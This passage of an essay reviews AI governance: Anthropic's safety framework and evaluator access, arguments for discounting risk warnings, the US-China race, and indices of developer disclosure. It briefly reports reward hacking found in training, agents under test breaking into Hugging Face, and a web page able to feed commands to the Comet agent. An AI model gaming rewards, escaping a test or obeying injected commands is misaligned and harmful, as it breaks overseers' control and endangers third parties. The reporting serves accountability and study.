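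Published safety frameworks and public commitments are better evidence than recruitment stories. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by GovAI, a research institute that studies AI governance. GovAI adds that these frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. When Amodei proposed giving outside evaluators the access that employees have, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports. Anthropic was more reserved in February, when it wrote that parts of its theory had worked out as it hoped, "but others have not", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety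 pledge as competition heats up*.

Amodei concedes that leading the field also speeds it up. He thinks the leader does the most to raise other companies' standards, but that a company can still raise them from behind. Zvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that if a company can set an example from second place, it has less excuse for racing to be first. Anthropic has not always been consistent on this. A list of complaints that Zvi reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* includes the company's comment that "you can't do safety from second place".

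### Why Amodei wants to slow down but not stop

In his November essay, Amodei calls a halt or pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that AI can be built safely. He writes about the benefits partly from experience. His father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later, and he himself survived a cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago.

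The benefits of AI are a reason not to abandon it, but a weaker reason not to delay it, and Amodei himself thinks an extra year or two for safety work could greatly reduce the risk. The danger from authoritarian states limits how long a delay can safely last without an agreement that includes China. His argument therefore depends heavily on his third reason, that people can learn to build AI safely in the time available. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, which leaves the judgment with the company.

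Lifland (2026), who writes for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *Reacting to Dario’s "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that Amodei has the timescale wrong. Lifland expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, negotiate during the pause, and resume only if a deal proved impossible. Amodei's plan might be enough if alignment needs one more year, but it fails if alignment needs ten, however sincerely Anthropic carries it out.

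In its framework, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, though it says this situation has not yet arisen. It still promises to delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong case that the model is safe, provided it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. Anthropic itself decides whether that condition holds, and expects that it will often lack the information to tell.

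### The company marks its own work

Of the tests of open weighing, developers come closest to passing the first, which is that the relevant facts are public. But each company still decides what to measure and what to publish. Anthropic may cut trade secrets from a Risk Report, along with details that could help an attacker. It discloses that it has made each cut, and at least 200 employees see the full text.

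Anthropic's judgment matters most when a measurement is supposed to trigger action. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined the company's internal data and estimated that its models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers credited much of this to help from AI, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. The estimate resembles the doubling that would cross Anthropic's last threshold, but that threshold concerns overall abilities and compares progress with the fastest sustained rate the company has seen without much help from AI. Anthropic itself decides whether the difference matters. In a February update on an earlier form of this threshold, Anthropic (2026) admitted that ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

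The framework requires an outside review only if Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the threshold and that the company's cuts to the public report are significant. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also ask for one. Otherwise, the chief executive and one designated officer make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate and what to build or release next. A decision needs approval from the board and the trust only when it rests largely on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway.

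Anthropic can also rewrite the framework, with its board's approval and after consulting the trust. In February it dropped what many readers had understood as a promise to pause on its own if necessary. The employee who led the rewrite defended the change in *responsible scaling policy v3* but accepted that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. Zvi concludes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the whole framework depends on trusting the company, since it can change the text at any time.

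Anthropic's tests do sometimes lead to changes. ITmedia reports that the company threw away three days of training on one model in February after seeing signs of reward hacking. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month, and a review found faults in more than 10 per cent of the environments. But Anthropic was correcting how it trained a model without letting anyone else help decide whether to train it, and the public learned the details only in August.

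People outside the company have even less say, and the developers' leaders don't claim otherwise. Altman conceded to the Security Council that San Francisco's labs cannot decide alone, and said that the most important decisions needed "democratic processes" and governments accountable to their people, according to The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). He also warned that anyone who claimed to be AI's only trustworthy steward could use the claim "to justify almost anything else", according to Legit.ng's *OpenAI and Anthropic CEOs Warn UN Security Council* (2026). The argument that careful companies must stay in front comes uncomfortably close to that claim. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises this objection to Amodei, who was proposing to set the pace of a race that his company was winning, shortly before it sold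 shares to the public.

### Evaluators and a law

Developers have responded by inviting inspectors in and asking for legislation. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors. They cannot see customers' data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, though it can require narrow cuts, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a cut was justified. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports the company's reasoning that some safety information would help criminals or competitors, so it shows that information to evaluators, who then tell the public what they conclude.

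These terms are a real improvement. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR reviewed the August Risk Report under older terms, working only from Anthropic's internal version. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) write in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have blocked the result but made no cuts, and that the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

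Anthropic compares the arrangement with bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. But METR has less power and independence than bank examiners, who work for an authority that can order a bank to change course. METR's staff can only publish, and the developers choose their evaluators. Embedded evaluators therefore make the facts more reliable, but they don't give outsiders the power to make or block decisions.

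A law could do that. In January Amodei wanted to start with rules requiring companies to be open about their safety practices, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). By November he also wanted mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, evaluators inside every frontier company, limits on recursive self-improvement, and a power to block the training or release of models whose safety had not kept up with their abilities. That last power would make AI regulation much more like the FDA's control over drugs. Since laws take time, he wants companies to agree on standards in the meantime. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes one experimental step, in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models.

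Anthropic's public position on legislation has not always matched its private drafts. Zvi, who also credits the company with several costly decisions, reports that a draft bill it shared with Congress would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it very hard for the federal government to block a model. In his November essay, Amodei writes that a federal law should mainly set a minimum, and that states should be free to go further in most areas.

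The developers also need governments that are willing to regulate. Amodei asked the Security Council for common testing standards, international reporting of serious incidents and a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). At the same meeting, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, opposed any global regulatory scheme, saying "You cannot govern technology you do not understand," according to The Indian Express.

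## The view that the warnings were considered and rightly discounted

Kratsios gave the Security Council a reason for refusing global rules when he said that nobody can govern a technology they do not understand, so his government did not ignore the request for them. People who defend such refusals say that the evidence of catastrophe is thin and experts disagree about it, that AI spreads slowly enough for societies to adapt, that early rules would protect the largest companies, or that restraint would help China. Their views differ, and some of them want governments to do far more than they have done.

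### Thin evidence and divided experts

The best-known expert to dismiss the danger is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that OpenAI's "leaky and horribly designed" test environment was to blame for the July break-in at Hugging Face. In his view the agents were only doing what OpenAI had asked, and such incidents are "totally preventable". He also called public talk of extinction by Amodei and Altman "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine", which makes it harder to argue that the warnings are advertising.

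If LeCun is right, the incident is not evidence that AI agents form their own aims, but it still supports Wiener's fear that a machine can do great damage while pursuing exactly the aim its makers gave it. And if better design would have prevented the break-in, a rule requiring better design looks like a sensible precaution. LeCun's explanation therefore counts against halting AI development, but hardly against requiring developers to secure their tests. He also blames the alarm on effective altruism, a philosophical movement that has long worried about AI, but that would not show the alarm is mistaken.

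In *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), the Georgetown University political scientists Fisher and Severini question how much the experts agreed. They start with the one-sentence statement on extinction from May 2023, which Guterres cited less than two weeks later as the view of "scientists and experts" when he proposed steps towards global governance of AI. Fisher and Severini argue that this description hid a disagreement about whether human-level AI would be a threat or a benefit, and a more basic one about whether AI will transform society.

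Fisher and Severini trace the more basic disagreement to assumptions that computer science can't settle, such as how far ahead anyone can predict and whether technology will stay on its present course. One of their examples is the American historian Henry Adams, who extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction to predict that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Hinton himself has attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to temperament, adding that he is "mildly depressed".

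Fisher and Severini conclude that anyone who calls a transformation inevitable has a great deal to prove. Most of the warnings don't depend on inevitability, though. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose work shaped much of the worry about superintelligence, claims only that it is likely if it is technically possible and present trends continue, and a regulator can act on a likelihood. Fisher and Severini also point out that believing in a coming transformation creates pressure to get there first, so their argument applies to the companies too.

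The disagreement also shows up in a survey of 4,260 AI researchers, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). Asked to name the one thing about AI that most worried them, only 3.4 per cent gave an answer about existential risk, while 10.6 per cent named malicious use, 9.9 per cent misuse, 8.8 per cent misinformation and 7.1 per cent jobs. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54 per cent of researchers saw more benefits than risks, 33 per cent thought the two roughly equal, and 9 per cent saw more risks. In April 2026 Nature contrasted the finding on existential risk with the growing number of warnings, according to Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026).

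That headline overstates the result. A researcher who gives extinction a 5 per cent chance, the median answer in the 2023 survey, could easily name misuse as the bigger worry. O'Donovan and his co-authors counted worries about alignment and control separately, and these made up another 4 per cent of answers. Only about 5 per cent of the people they invited completed the survey, and 77 per cent of the respondents worked at universities or research organisations, so the survey is a poor guide to opinion inside the developers. They ran it in June and July 2024, two years before the events that alarmed many of the developers' staff.

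The same researchers don't want governments to leave the industry alone. Two-thirds said that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' effects on the world, and only a quarter thought companies should be free to train models on any public text or images. A majority thought industry had too much influence over the priorities of AI research. The survey is a reason to give extinction less weight than the people who warn about it most loudly do, but not a reason to discount warnings in general. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of exaggerated claims about AI, takes a similar view in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), where he calls extinction by 2030 an absurd fantasy and says AI is already doing harm.

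Better evidence could refute the argument that the warnings were rightly discounted because the evidence for them was thin, and some appeared in 2026. Rehak (2025) wrote in *AI Narrative Breakdown* that every existing AI system, including large language models, is the kind built for a specific task. That is hard to maintain now that general-purpose models write software, help with AI research and break into other companies' computers. His view that responsibility lies with the organisations that build and deploy AI has held up much better.

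Disagreement about catastrophe remains, but it isn't a reason for a government to wait. *Radical Optionality*, a set of proposals for governing AI under uncertainty, argues that delay carries its own risks. A government that cites uncertainty while declining to make developers produce evidence helps to prolong that uncertainty.

### Slow adoption and strong defences

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who want governments to set aside numerical estimates of extinction, make the most developed case against drastic action in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They call AI normal because they think people can keep control of it, as they have of earlier technologies, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They still class it with major technologies such as electricity and the internet. Narayanan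 told Persuasion, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, that threats to humanity are a valid concern and that he is glad people study them.

They argue that a discovery affects society in stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, individuals and firms adopt the products, and use spreads through society. Invention can speed up enormously while the spread stays slow. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they had redesigned their buildings and working methods around it, and productivity gains took nearly forty years to appear after Edison opened his first central power station. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours.

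Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One company's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, and by then the prediction was of little use. Narayanan and Kapoor expect caution about such failures, and regulation that enforces it, to spread AI's large effects over decades.

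In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call a catastrophe from misaligned AI a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and further research could show whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth, until more measurements resolved the question. They also expect dangerous systems to fail early. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips as fast as possible tried to steal them, they argue, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with something important.

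Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that build resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, over nonproliferation, which limits who can have powerful AI. To counter AI-written scam emails, for example, they would improve email filters rather than try to build a model that can't write a misleading email. They think limits would leave powerful AI with a few companies, so that one leak or flaw could expose everyone who relied on them. They add that a liberal state should not restrict freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Bengio also argues from consent, but he objects that nobody agreed to the risk, while they object that many people don't accept the premises of the restrictions.

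They acknowledge that making powerful models openly available is a gamble. It would spread power and help defenders if AI is a normal technology, but it could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend releasing models openly but cautiously, and being ready to change course.

The journalist Derek Thompson challenged Kapoor and Narayanan on this point in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). He accepted that the economy looked normal, with average growth and unemployment below 5 per cent, but he didn't accept that the dangers did, because AI develops abilities that surprise even its makers. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in May 2026 in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They agreed that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to change how they work. Their case on misuse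 therefore depends on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers and whether societies prepare.

They also argue that restrictions would gain little time, since openly available models trail the best ones by only months. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later undid the restrictions, and online banking came to rely on encryption. Restrictions could still help if defenders used the months well, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders that time.

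Adoption too fast for regulators to catch up with, or a sudden jump in what AI can do, would undermine the whole framework. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July lecture to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) said the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. He has since helped to found a research organisation that will look for signs of one. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) reports that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected research papers written by frontier AI agents. This is useful evidence against the fear that AI can already replace AI researchers, although Narayanan and Kapoor's list of their essays, *At a glance*, describes it as early evidence from two case studies.

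It is still reasonable to assume that economic change will be slow, but less reasonable than before to assume that dangerous systems will fail harmlessly in early trials. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI's risks arise mainly when people deploy it, rather than while companies are developing it. The July agents harmed an outside company while still in a test, where developers are supposed to catch such behaviour. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a critical essay, objects more generally that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first even if AI is unlike earlier technologies. Its author still thinks some of Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct.

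Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, governments have not followed their advice. Before May 2026, Narayanan summed up the world's readiness for catastrophic risks in the slides *AI as Normal Technology* as "we have work to do but we're on track". That May, he and Kapoor called the record on resilience "underwhelming". They had yet to see concrete federal action even on measures that both sides of the debate support, such as transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers. By November, Kapoor and colleagues were calling resilience the most neglected defence.

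A review in the legal journal Jotwell points out that the argument also doesn't extend to laws on the harms of existing AI, such as deepfakes, lost jobs and environmental damage. Narayanan and Kapoor think that if AI is a normal technology, inequality, job losses and surveillance matter far more than extinction. An official who cites them to dismiss DAIR's complaints would be misreading them.

### Rules that protect the companies already in front

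In 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote a 7,000-word essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, because he thought a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington, Shin (2023) reports in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*. He wanted big AI companies to be free to build as fast as they could, but he opposed rules that would protect them from competition. He suspected some chief executives of warning about AI to get such rules. Fisher and Severini quote him describing the result as a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" safe from start-ups and open-source rivals.

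At an international AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, US vice-president JD Vance said, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," and that his subject was "AI opportunity" (Nover, 2025, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*). He also said that when a dominant company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company (Roll Call, 2025, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*). He feared that a new industrial revolution would never happen if overregulation deterred innovators from taking risks (VOA, *The U.S. Will Continue To Be the 'Gold Standard' in AI*). He acknowledged that this did not mean all safety concerns "go out the window" (Hodges, 2025, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*).

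The argument is strongest on costs, since rich companies can afford to follow strict rules more easily than start-ups can. Regulators could address much of this objection by exempting smaller developers, as long as those developers can't build the most dangerous models. That condition gets harder to meet as training becomes cheaper.

The evidence on motives is mixed. The draft bill that Zvi attributes to Anthropic is the kind of request Andreessen and Vance had in mind. Amodei's November proposal is harder to explain as self-protection, because it includes a power to block the training or release of his own company's models. Even if a company asks for a rule for selfish reasons, the rule can still be good for the public.

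Andreessen, who invests in AI, also assumes that the market will stay open if governments keep out of it. Yet a few developers came to dominate the American industry without any licensing law, because training frontier models is so expensive. Rules also don't always slow a technology down. Narayanan and Kapoor call the choice between regulation and adoption a false one, citing a 2000 American law that helped online commerce grow by giving electronic signatures legal force, and the rapid rise in small drone registrations after the aviation regulator set clear rules in 2016. Andreessen's critics would need similar results for AI to refute him. Nobody has yet measured whether the benefits that early AI rules would delay are larger than the harms they would prevent.

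### The race with China

The Trump administration's main argument is competition with China. The Times of Israel reports that in September 2026, the day before the Security Council met, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States was leading China "by a lot" and that he was "not going to stifle growth" of AI. Andreessen had called Chinese dominance the greatest risk. He expected China's Communist Party to spread its system of control through the phone networks, loans and apps it supplies to other countries.

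The argument holds only if American rules slow American companies more than Chinese ones and an early lead brings a lasting advantage. If the lead is as large as Trump said, the United States has room for some caution, and Amodei wants to use part of the lead for safety work. If rivals can match the best American models within months, as Kapoor and Narayanan believe, slowing down would give up the lead, but the lead wouldn't last long even if American companies hurried.

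Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that countries become powerful by inventing the best model. Citing the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, they argue that countries gain more from using a technology across the whole economy. Careless use, in their view, mostly hurts the country that permits it, so they see no general reason for governments to compete by dropping safety rules. They compare AI to nuclear technology, where countries raced to build weapons but not power stations. They exclude military AI from this reasoning, though military advantage is a large part of what worries people about China.

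Bengio replies that no member of the Security Council can contain the danger alone. People who argue for racing assume that the winner will control what it builds, but he warns that it might not. An American lead would not protect anyone if an American company lost control of a powerful system.

An agreement that the United States and China could both verify would remove most of the case for racing. Before Trump met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in September 2026, their governments discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Such a system would fall far short of an agreement to limit AI, and the lack of that agreement is still the best support for the case for racing. But the talks weaken the claim that the two countries can't cooperate on AI at all.

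### Where the three views part

Some of the dispute is about values, such as how much risk is worth taking for a cure. Much of it is about what companies and governments have actually done, and six questions decide most of that:

1. **Do companies tell the public what they know?** Developers say that their published tests and risk reports do this. If they hold back important findings, officials who discounted the warnings did so on incomplete evidence.
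2. **Do companies act on their own warnings?** A developer that accepts real costs to reduce a danger gives outsiders a reason to believe both the warning and the company. One that races ahead regardless strengthens the critics, or the suspicion that it never believed what it said.
3. **How do companies treat staff who warn?** Employees can see evidence that nobody else can. If speaking out costs them their jobs, silence from the rest says little about whether a system is safe.
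4. **Did governments' answers have force?** A reasoned refusal, an unenforceable promise and an order that stops a release are very different replies to a warning, and only the last can make a company change course against its will.
5. **Has the public had a say?** The critics' central complaint is that it hasn't. Officials can answer that voters elected them, which is a better answer if AI was an issue that voters could weigh.
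6. **Does the gap between warnings and rules come from judgement or from obstacles?** If officials examined the case for rules and found it weak, the warnings were discounted in the proper sense. If lobbying or deadlock stopped rules that officials wanted, they were not. Kapoor and Narayanan, who would rather governments avoided drastic restrictions, blame the American failure to build resilience on decades of accumulating vetoes and procedure.

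## How much developers and other large companies disclose

Readers of a system card can't see what the company left out. To try to find out, several groups of researchers have listed what outsiders would want to know and checked how much of it each company has made public. Their results are less flattering than the developers' own account, because system cards, though long, cover some subjects thoroughly and others hardly at all.

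### A hundred questions for each company

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has scored developers of general-purpose models, also called foundation models, since 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions. Of these, 34 are about what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 about the model itself, including its risks, and 36 about what happens after release. Sayash Kapoor, co-author of "AI as Normal Technology", is one of the researchers.

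A company earns a point by publishing the specific information an indicator describes. For one of the points, earlier editions accepted any clear description of several of a model's abilities, but in 2025 the company had to list the abilities it had deliberately trained the model to have. Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed on 89.4 per cent of the 1,300 decisions. They then showed each company its draft score, and the exchanges that followed raised scores by nearly 10 points on average.

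The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.7 in 2025. The 2025 scores ranged from 14, for xAI and the image company Midjourney, to 95 for IBM, the index's highest score so far. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. The researchers suggest that such companies want to avoid the bottom of the ranking but have little reason to aim for the top.

The three averages are not directly comparable, because the researchers changed their method and the set of companies they scored. In 2023 they searched for public information themselves. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, and much of that year's improvement came from facts that companies revealed for the first time in those reports. For 2025 the researchers kept only nine indicators unchanged, adapted 36, making several of them stricter, and wrote 55 new ones. They also scored DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and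 Midjourney for the first time, and all four scored below the average.

Six companies appear in all three editions, so comparing them at least removes the effect of the newcomers:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2023 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | +41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | +27 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | +10 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | +1 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | −13 |
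| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | −23 |

All six companies scored lower in 2025 than in 2024. Stricter questions probably explain some of the drop, but they can't easily explain why Meta lost 29 points and Amazon only two. Meta and OpenAI were the two most open of the six in 2023 and the two least open in 2025.

There is also more direct evidence that some companies now disclose less. OpenAI disclosed in 2024 that it used Microsoft's computers, but did not name a provider in 2025. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 that set out which kinds of behaviour were off limits, but published no such report for Llama 4. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74 per cent in 2024 to 30 per cent in 2025. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined in 2025.

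Anthropic was the only one of the six that did not write its own report in 2025, although it responded to the researchers' draft. Companies that did not write their own reports scored about half as high as the others on average, partly because only a company can volunteer facts it has never published. Anthropic's small drop in score since 2024 may therefore reflect how it took part rather than a decision to disclose less.

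### More about dangers than about people

Scores by topic are more useful than the totals for judging whether developers publicly weigh their effects on society. The table gives the share of available points that four developers earned on each of seven topics, and the average for all 13 companies.

| Topic | Average | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the company acquired its training data | 31% | 25% | 8% | 33% | 33% |
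| Computing power, energy and water | 26% | 0% | 0% | 11% | 22% |
| Risks of the model | 32% | 60% | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Safeguards built into the model | 37% | 80% | 80% | 40% | 0% |
| How much people use the model, and for what | 25% | 60% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Who uses it, and in which products | 29% | 29% | 14% | 29% | 14% |
| Rules for users | 69% | 100% | 60% | 80% | 40% |

Anthropic and OpenAI scored well on risks and safeguards, which supports their claim that they discuss the dangers of their models in public. They disclose far less about how they make the models, and neither earned more than three of the 34 points for what goes into a model. Ten of the 13 companies, including both, disclosed none of the key facts about environmental effects. No company published detailed figures on how much people use its main model.

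A company could get a perfect score on the sixth topic, "impact", without disclosing most of what the critics want to know. The topic's seven indicators cover the main products that use a model, the number of people who use them, the largest corporate and government customers, and whether the company has published an assessment of the benefits. None covers lost jobs or harm to people who never chose to use the product.

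Companies are also more willing to publish what their models can do than what might go wrong. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their models' abilities, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results on release. The researchers point out that good test scores attract customers, while disclosing a risk may help someone sue.

Anthropic left 27 of the 100 indicators unanswered because it considered the information proprietary. Google argued that exact figures on computing power could help competitors, and perhaps attackers, reconstruct its methods. These are reasonable grounds for keeping some things secret. But IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, published their computing, energy and water use and what their models cost to build, so disclosure is at least possible. It is probably easier for them, since their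 customers are businesses that want assurances about what they are buying, and IBM's model cost only about $10 million.

The index has other limits. Each indicator counts for one point, so disclosing an organisation chart earns as much as disclosing the results of a risk evaluation. The index measures only openness, so a company can also earn points by disclosing bad practices. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index also grades how companies manage AI's dangers. The 2025 scores describe the models that companies offered in May of that year. They predate Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report and METR's access to the company's internal systems, so they probably understate how much Anthropic now discloses about catastrophic risk.

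### What happens once people use the models

Partnership on AI, a non-profit founded in 2016 by Amazon, Facebook (now Meta), Google, IBM and Microsoft, focuses on the period after a model's release. For its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), two analysts reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports on 13 providers. They split four practices into 19 activities and judged how far companies had adopted them (Smith, 2026, *Report on foundation model impacts released*).

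The analysts rated the leaders in each practice separately from the rest of the field. The leaders had made "significant" progress on sharing information about usage and "moderate" progress on the other three practices: supporting research on social effects, reporting incidents and breaches of the rules, and sharing what users complain about. The rest of the field did worst on incidents, where its progress was "limited". These categories are rough. On usage, the published summary rates the rest of the field as "limited" in one table and "moderate" in another.

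Partnership on AI concludes that the public knows more than ever about how people use AI and what it may do to jobs, but still doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are. Providers report the child sexual abuse material that users upload or generate, but outsiders can't tell how often people misuse models in other ways. Several providers have warned that entry-level workers may suffer, but none has published research on the abuse of workers or on how companies recruit the people who prepare their data. The DAIR authors accused the industry of ignoring these data workers, among others.

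Companies increasingly report security problems privately to each other and to governments. This helps defenders react quickly but does little to help the public decide whether AI is worth its risks.

The ratings should carry less weight than the findings about what is missing. They measure progress, so a company that used to publish almost nothing can earn a good rating while still publishing little. Five of the rated providers also founded the organisation that rated them, but bias in their favour is less of a worry because it still reached an unwelcome conclusion about them.

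### Agents without documents

System cards usually describe models, but many people now use models inside agents, whose behaviour also depends on the tools, memory and permissions their makers give them. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, looked for public information on 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. They filled in 45 fields for each agent from documents, websites and demonstrations, then gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries. The developers of only four agents sent substantive comments.

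Researchers who reviewed 30 AI agents found agent-specific system cards for only four: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. They recorded 45 fields of information for each agent, eight of them about safety, and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 safety entries. The developers of 25 agents had published no results from their own safety tests, and for 23 agents there was no information about tests by outsiders. Claude Code was the only agent with public information in all eight safety fields.

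According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, 13 of the 30 agents in the index work at the highest levels of autonomy, and the developers of only four of those have published any safety evaluation of the agent itself. Perplexity's Comet, a web browser that carries out tasks for its user, works with as little human supervision as any agent in the index, and the researchers found no safety evaluation of it. Security specialists had already discovered that a malicious web page could feed it commands.

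The researchers read documents and did not test the agents, so an empty field doesn't prove that a company skipped a test. A firm that sells agents to businesses may share its results with customers under contract. Most of the agents run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which publish their own system cards, but those cards can't cover what another company later adds. The number of empty fields rose from 198 in the university's February announcement to 227 in the paper, while the number of agents with their own system cards stayed at four.

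### The world's largest companies

Most organisations that affect people through AI, such as banks deciding on loans and employers choosing staff, don't train frontier models. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) checked whether the world's largest listed companies publicly acknowledge that AI carries risks. They took the 100 largest by market value in December 2025 and a random 100 from the next 900. They searched 539 documents, including an annual report from every company, for 24 risks from a catalogue kept at MIT. A language model did the first sorting, and people checked every classification.

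A company counted as acknowledging a risk if it recognised in public that the risk existed or was relevant to it, whether or not it described a response. Even by this low standard, 32 of the 100 largest companies acknowledged none of the 24 risks. The researchers estimate that 62 per cent of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none, with a margin of error from 54 to 70 per cent. The margin is wide because 100 randomly chosen companies represent the 900 outside the top 100.

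The top 100 most often acknowledged risks with familiar legal or commercial consequences. Forty-one per cent acknowledged discrimination, 35 per cent weapons and cyberattacks, 29 per cent fraud and 26 per cent loss of privacy. Only three of the 100 mentioned unemployment and inequality. None mentioned the concentration of power or the danger that companies racing each other will neglect safety.

The researchers compared these figures with 272 AI risk experts' ratings of how severe each risk was likely to be by 2030, and found no reliable relationship. Three of the five risks that the experts rated most severe were among those that companies mentioned least. Other experts might rank the risks differently, since researchers disagree so much about the worst outcomes. But the raw counts don't depend on these ratings, and they show that very few large companies discuss how AI may affect employment.

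Thirteen of the 100 largest companies develop general-purpose models, among them Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba. Eleven of the 13 acknowledged discrimination, and only two acknowledged misalignment. The sample contains only listed companies, so it can't show whether AI developers in general hide their concerns about misalignment. OpenAI and Anthropic, which have published more than most about misalignment, were not listed, and neither was DeepSeek.

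Some companies, such as cement makers, may mention few AI risks because they have little to report. Companies in the group that includes mining, construction and most manufacturing acknowledged an average of 0.6 risks each, compared with 7.1 in the information sector. But where the experts judged a sector "extremely vulnerable" to a risk, companies in that sector failed to mention it 77 per cent of the time. Companies may also be managing risks that they don't discuss. Seventy-one of the top 100 described some measure to reduce AI risks, though they rarely explained which risk it addressed.

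The researchers may also have missed documents. They invited 178 companies to correct the record, and 16 replied. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the work and reviewed its design, though the researchers say it had no influence on the analysis. Saeri and colleagues suggest that regulators ask every large company about the same short list of risks, and add others based on its industry and its role in AI. There is some evidence that this could also change how companies behave. After Britain required listed companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions, those companies cut them by about 8 per cent relative to similar firms elsewhere in Europe.

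### What economists and investors learn

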